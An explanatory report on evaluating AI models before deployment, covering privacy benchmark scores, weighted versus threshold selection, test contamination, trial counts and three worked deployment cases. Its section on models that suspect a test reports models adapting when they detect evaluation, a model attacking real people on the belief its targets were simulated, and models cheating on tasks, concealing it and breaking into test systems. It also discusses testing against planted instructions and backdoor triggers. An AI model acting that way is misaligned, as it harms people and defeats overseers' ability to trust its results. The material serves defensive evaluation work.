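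Deniz and colleagues also compared successive generations in seven model families. Privacy scores fell by between 2 and 22 points in five of them, barely changed in Gemini and rose by one point in Grok. They conclude that more capable models tend to be worse at privacy, though not inevitably. Some of the comparisons are weak evidence for this because the models differ in size. The largest drop, 21.7 points, is between GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-5 mini, and the Llama comparison is between a model with three billion parameters and a far larger one.

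### What the privacy score measures

The privacy score is the average of four tests. The table shows the results for three hosted models, using aiXamine's names and averaging the variants of each test.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude-4.5 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing to disclose data such as bank details | 98.8 | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| Agreeing with people's judgements about privacy | 82.7 | 85.7 | 81.4 |
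| Not reproducing e-mail addresses from Enron | 96.3 | 46.8 | 10.0 |
| Not reproducing names, dates and places from court cases | 86.7 | 83.0 | 88.5 |
| Privacy score | 91.1 | 78.7 | 69.4 |

Almost all of the difference between these models comes from the Enron test. Enron was an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its employees' e-mails later became public. Without this test, all three would score about 89.

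It's also unclear how much of the Enron result is memorisation. Claude-4.5 scored 91.5 when the prompt contained no examples and 2.0 when it contained five. The model had memorised the same text in both cases, so the examples must have changed how it responded. They may have made it less likely to refuse, or they may have revealed a pattern, since many company addresses combine a first and last name. A model that is good at spotting patterns could then get a bad privacy score for working out addresses it hadn't memorised.

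None of the four tests gives a model a confidential record and asks it to write a letter. The test of privacy judgements comes closest, but models often answer questions about privacy better than they protect it in practice. For a hospital, the aiXamine score therefore can't replace tests in which the model writes letters.

### The same scores with two sets of weights

A plain average gives all nine services equal weight. Deniz and colleagues also ranked the top 15 models under six profiles with different weights, such as healthcare, code assistance and customer service. Four models came first under at least one profile. Switching between two profiles reversed the order of 27% of model pairs on average. GPT-4o ranged from first for research to fourteenth for code assistance.

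A deployer can make such a ranking with a weighted sum,

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ,

where sᵢ is a model's score for one service and wᵢ is the weight of that service. The weights add up to 1. Suppose a hospital gives privacy a weight of 0.4, hallucination 0.3, over-refusal 0.2 and jailbreaks 0.1. GPT-4o then gets 0.4 × 91.1 + 0.3 × 77.5 + 0.2 × 94.4 + 0.1 × 51.4 = 83.7. A company with a chatbot open to the public might instead give jailbreaks 0.5, privacy and hallucination 0.2 each, and over-refusal 0.1.

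| | GPT-4o | Claude-4.5 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | 91.1 | 78.7 | 69.4 |
| Hallucination | 77.5 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| Over-refusal | 94.4 | 82.3 | 87.9 |
| Jailbreak robustness | 51.4 | 98.5 | 90.2 |
| Total with the hospital's weights | 83.7 | 82.0 | 79.5 |
| Total with the chatbot's weights | 68.9 | 89.4 | 84.6 |

The hospital ranks GPT-4o first, and the chatbot company ranks it last. All three models now have successors, so the example is useful for showing how to choose a model, not which one to buy.

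Removing the Enron test reverses the hospital's ranking, with totals of 87.4 for GPT-5, 86.3 for Claude-4.5 and 83.0 for GPT-4o. A deployer should therefore look at the tests behind each score before spending time on the weights.

### Why minimum thresholds are better for sensitive uses

In a weighted sum, a strength can offset an unrelated weakness. With the hospital's weights, gaining 20 points for over-refusal offsets losing 10 points for privacy. Few hospitals would knowingly accept more leaks in exchange for fewer unnecessary refusals.

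A threshold prevents this trade. The deployer sets a minimum tᵢ for each essential property and rejects any model for which sᵢ < tᵢ. If the hospital required at least 70 on all four scores, it would reject GPT-4o for its jailbreak score of 51.4 and GPT-5 for its privacy score of 69.4, leaving only Claude-4.5. GPT-5 would miss the threshold by 0.6 points because of old e-mail addresses unrelated to patients. Thresholds should therefore apply to specific failures, such as another patient's data appearing in a letter, rather than to broad scores.

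Steinle acknowledges that some uses impose hard constraints. For example, an intrusion alarm that arrives too late is useless, however accurate it is. But his own method uses weighted sums. It draws many random sets of weights, centred on the user's priorities, and recommends the model that ranks first most often. Steinle prefers this to Pareto optimality, which rejects a model only if another is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. On DecodingTrust and TrustLLM results, Pareto optimality never eliminated more than 48% of the models, and about half of those it kept didn't rank first under any of 100 million sets of weights.

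Steinle takes this as evidence against Pareto optimality, but it also shows a problem with weighted sums. Suppose one model scores 100 for privacy and 0 for accuracy, another scores 0 and 100, and a third scores 45 on both. Whatever the weights, one of the first two gets a weighted average of at least 50, so the third never ranks first. Yet the third is the only one that meets a minimum of 40 on both, and probably the only one a hospital could use.

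Thresholds have drawbacks too. Test results vary by chance, so a model just above a threshold may be no better than one just below it. If the thresholds are too strict, no model will pass. That result can still be useful if it leads the deployer to restrict the task or add safeguards instead of accepting the least bad model. To choose among models that pass, the deployer can use a weighted sum or pick the one its staff find most helpful.

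### Contaminated tests and changing versions

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. The model may then score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. This is a risk for aiXamine because it uses public datasets, some of them years old. Deniz and colleagues don't include contamination in their list of limitations.

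In their results, the five Qwen3.5 models with at least four billion parameters scored between 98 and 100 for jailbreak robustness, but only 29 to 48 on two other safety tests. The high jailbreak scores are suspicious because the models' training may have covered those jailbreaks or similar ones. Deniz and colleagues describe safety training in general as a kind of overfitting, in which models learn to refuse familiar risks but not to recognise new ones. A deployer can avoid much of this problem by writing new test cases and keeping them private.

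A score can also become outdated because providers may update a hosted model without notice. Deniz and colleagues therefore recorded each hosted model's exact identifier and the date they last tested it, and a deployer should do the same.

The surrounding software often changes even faster. Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), a vendor survey focusing on 95 engineering leaders whose organizations use AI, found that 70% of regulated enterprises rebuilt the software around their agents at least every three months. If testing takes six weeks, a company that rebuilds every three months will spend half its time running software it hasn't finished testing.

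### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

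Anthropic has published figures on this problem for Claude Mythos 5.2. Using interpretability tools, investigators found signs that the model treated a situation as a test, and that this influenced something it did, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The figure for three earlier models was 32–36%. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gives little indication of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a deployer can't correct the audit's results for this effect.

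A model can also become more dangerous when it suspects it is being tested. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. A deployer should therefore not dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model thought the situation was fake.

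Models can also cheat to get a better result. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in an AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most didn't disclose it when asked. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. When a configuration error made one task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems. A deployer should keep the expected answers somewhere the model can't reach, and check how it reached a sample of its good results.

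These problems probably affect some tests more than others. A request to draft a referral letter from a realistic record looks much like ordinary work, while a mailbox with six slightly odd messages looks like a test. The deployer can make its tests harder to recognise by using realistic data and tools that return consistent results. It can also run the same cases twice, once in a test environment and once, with fictitious data, mixed into daily traffic. If the failure rates differ clearly, the test environment is a poor guide to real use.

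### How many trials a deployer needs

If n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the hospital's letters. At that confidence level, 300 trials without a failure put the rate below about 1%, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. Even one failure raises the number of trials needed to support the same limit.

| Failures in the test | Upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence | Trials to show under 1% | Trials to show under 0.1% |
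| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 | 7,800 |

The calculation assumes that the checkers notice every failure. If they notice only 80% of them, the limit for a clean test rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Running one letter 300 times mostly tests that letter, and 300 letters from ten templates may reveal little more than ten letters would.

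Choosing the best of many candidates makes a clean result less convincing. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If a hospital tests 20 such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The same problem arises if the hospital keeps adjusting one model's instructions and retesting until nothing goes wrong. It should therefore test its final choice again on cases that played no part in the selection.

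Comparing two good models requires a large test. A hospital would need about 3,800 letters per model, with a separate set for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2% and 3%. With 300 letters per model, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

None of this applies directly to attackers, who look for a case that fails instead of drawing one at random. To prepare for attackers, the deployer needs testers who know the system and can adapt their attacks.

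### Systems that passed their tests and then failed

Systems that pass a company's tests often still fail in use. In a survey of 157 enterprises published by VentureBeat (2026) in July, half had released an agent or other language-model feature that passed internal tests and then failed a customer. Only one in twenty fully trusted automated testing, yet two thirds already released some changes based on automated tests alone or were working towards it. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports that in October, 42% of the companies that tested before release said failures had slipped past their tests, and about half of those failures reached customers.

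These surveys are good evidence that passing an internal test is often not enough. In the July survey, the most commonly cited weakness was a mismatch between tests and real outcomes. The figures don't give the failure rate of a tested system, because a company with one failure in 50 releases counts the same as one with a failure in its only release. The surveys also don't compare companies that test with companies that don't, so they don't show that testing is useless. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* notes that respondents to the earlier survey selected themselves.

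A deployer can't count on research in its own field to cover security and privacy. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) reviewed 35 studies of language models in urban transport. Only two had implemented any security measures, and only one had explicitly taken privacy into account.

Kota recommends building privacy tests around specific ways a system could fail. Each test record should state who is asking, what they are allowed to see, what triggers the test, what should happen and how to recognise a failure. It should also list the versions involved, the person responsible for fixing a failure and the changes that require a new test. One useful technique is to put a canary, an invented piece of data that would be harmless if it leaked, into a restricted document. If the canary appears in an answer, a link or a tool request outside its permitted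 area, the system has failed, even if the answer looks sensible.

### The hospital's letter assistant

The hospital can rule out some models without testing them, for example any hosted model whose provider won't sign a data-processing contract or offer zero retention, any model from a reseller that won't name its supplier, and any model fine-tuned on identifiable patient records. An open-weight model on the hospital's own servers avoids the problems with contracts and resellers, so the hospital should start with one and get it directly from its developer.

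It should set the pass marks before anyone sees the results. A reasonable plan might look like this:

| What the test checks | Cases | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another patient's data in a draft | 3,000 fictitious patients | No failures |
| The same for twins, shared names and duplicate patient numbers | 300 fictitious patients | No failures |
| Wrong or missing diagnoses and doses | 1,000 past letters | No more errors than in the letters staff wrote |
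| Improper disclosure after a change of recipient | 300 pairs of letters | No failures |
| Instructions planted in scanned referrals | Testers who adapt their attacks | Allergies and medication still correct in every letter |
| Refusal of legitimate clinical requests | 300 requests | No more than three refusals |

The hospital needs separate cases for twins because a random sample would probably miss them. If a fault affects one letter in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 letters has a 26% chance of including at least one faulty letter. The allergies and medication should stay correct because the record system inserts them. The attacks therefore test that software as well as the model.

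A model that passes the 3,000-patient test could still produce up to 200 faulty drafts among the hospital's 200,000 letters a year. If clinicians catch 80% of the errors that staff plant in drafts, and notice real errors as often as planted ones, up to 40 letters a year could still go out with another patient's data. The hospital should compare that number with how often staff make the same mistake now. If 40 is too many, stricter control over which records enter the context will help more than a slightly better model.

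Some of the evidence the hospital would want doesn't exist. Nobody knows how carefully its clinicians will check drafts after a year in which nearly every draft was right. The hospital can test this by planting a few errors every month and tracking how many of them the clinicians find, with a safeguard that stops those letters from going out. All of aiXamine's tests are in English, so they offer little guidance to a hospital that writes its letters in German or Welsh.

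It should rerun the relevant tests after any change to the model, its numerical precision, its instructions, the record search or the letter templates. It should also retest when it starts receiving a new type of document, such as handwritten referrals, or after a single confirmed case of one patient's data appearing in another's signed letter.

Among the open-weight models that pass, the hospital should choose the one whose drafts clinicians correct least. If none passes, it can run the same tests on a hosted model with zero retention. If that model also fails, the hospital should use the assistant only to find and summarise passages for the treating clinician, and let staff write the letters.

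### The mail agent

The mail agent reads strangers' messages, so its owner should first rule out any setup, whatever the model, that lets the agent make payments, install software or send files outside the office without approval. The owner should also reject any model if they can't find test results on planted instructions for its exact version, including results after repeated attempts. This excludes many models but still leaves the owner a choice.

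Using the chatbot weights from the earlier example would be a mistake here. They emphasise resistance to attack, but a jailbreak score is weak evidence of resistance to planted instructions.

Software limits and the model's judgement need different tests. The owner can test the software limits by checking each route out of the office a few times and reviewing the code. To test the model, the office needs skilled attackers and a copy of the mailbox with canaries planted in it. The office should also give the agent narrow tasks, such as summarising one contract, place tempting files in neighbouring folders, and check the logs to see whether the agent opened them.

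The owner should count these results by scenario. Suppose that testers make 100 attempts in each of 30 scenarios and never succeed. Attempts within a scenario resemble each other, so the 3,000 failed attempts don't show that attacks succeed less than 0.1% of the time. If each scenario counts as one trial, the result shows only that such attackers would succeed in fewer than about 10% of similar scenarios. The office also needs to know how many ordinary messages the agent handles correctly, because a model that ignores every request from a stranger would pass all the attack tests.

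The main gap in the evidence is how the agent will fare against people who keep attacking it for months. Published tests last days or weeks and rarely use the office's own tools. A model may also be more careful in a test mailbox than in a real one. These are good reasons to give the agent few permissions at first and add more only after it has worked well for some time.

A new model version, tool, permission or connected account should trigger a retest, and so should a newly published attack that works on the model or a closely related one.

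Claude Opus 5 is a sensible starting point because it had the lowest attack success rate in the most recent comparison of models from several companies. A newer model would be a good alternative if its published results on similar tests are at least as strong. With either model, the agent should file messages, propose appointments and draft replies, but a person should send anything addressed to a stranger. An office that can't enforce these limits outside the model should not connect the agent to a mailbox.

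### The ministry's closed network

The ministry can't use a hosted model, because restricted papers must not leave its network. It should also reject a model if the developer offers no separate way to verify the file, if the file format can run code, or if nobody can say which base model it comes from. A model is ruled out immediately if it has a confirmed backdoor trigger, or if its developer could be pressured by a hostile government that would gain from misleading ministers. For many foreign ministries, this last condition excludes Chinese models, even those with excellent test results.

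Officials then need to test whether the remaining models' summaries are accurate and fair. To test accuracy, they can have each model summarise old papers that are no longer sensitive, and they can count the important points it omits or distorts. To test for political slant, they can adapt CrowdStrike's method and have the model summarise 300 pairs of documents that differ only in the country they describe. Assessors then read the summaries with the country names removed and choose the more favourable one in each pair. If the model treats the two countries alike, each should be favoured about 150 times. A split more uneven than 167 to 133 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time and would justify a closer look.

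Access controls need their own tests. Staff can place canaries in files at each clearance level and have officials with lower clearance try to get them through searches, summaries and follow-up questions. The pass mark should be zero leaks. If a canary leaks, the ministry should fix the search software instead of telling the model not to reveal it.

The ministry will still lack evidence that the model has no secret trigger, because the slant test would almost certainly miss one. Repeating the tests with the system's clock set forward takes little effort and might expose a crude trigger based on the date, but it would not expose a more sophisticated one. For this threat, the ministry should give more weight to the supplier's motives and the limits on how officials use the summaries than to any test score.

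The ministry's copy of the model doesn't change, so the ministry needs fewer routine retests than the hospital or the mail agent's owner. It should test again when it changes the instructions, the search software or the kinds of documents it processes, and when researchers publish a better scanner or report a fault in the model or its base model. Because the ministry's network is closed, someone has to follow these reports from outside it.

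The best choice for the ministry is the model that produces the most accurate summaries among the open-weight models that pass and come from a developer no hostile state can direct. A weaker model with published training data is preferable only if the ministry employs people who will examine that data. Officials will need each summary to link to its sources even with the best model. If no suitable developer offers a good enough model, the ministry should use software that finds the relevant passages and leave the summarising to its officials.
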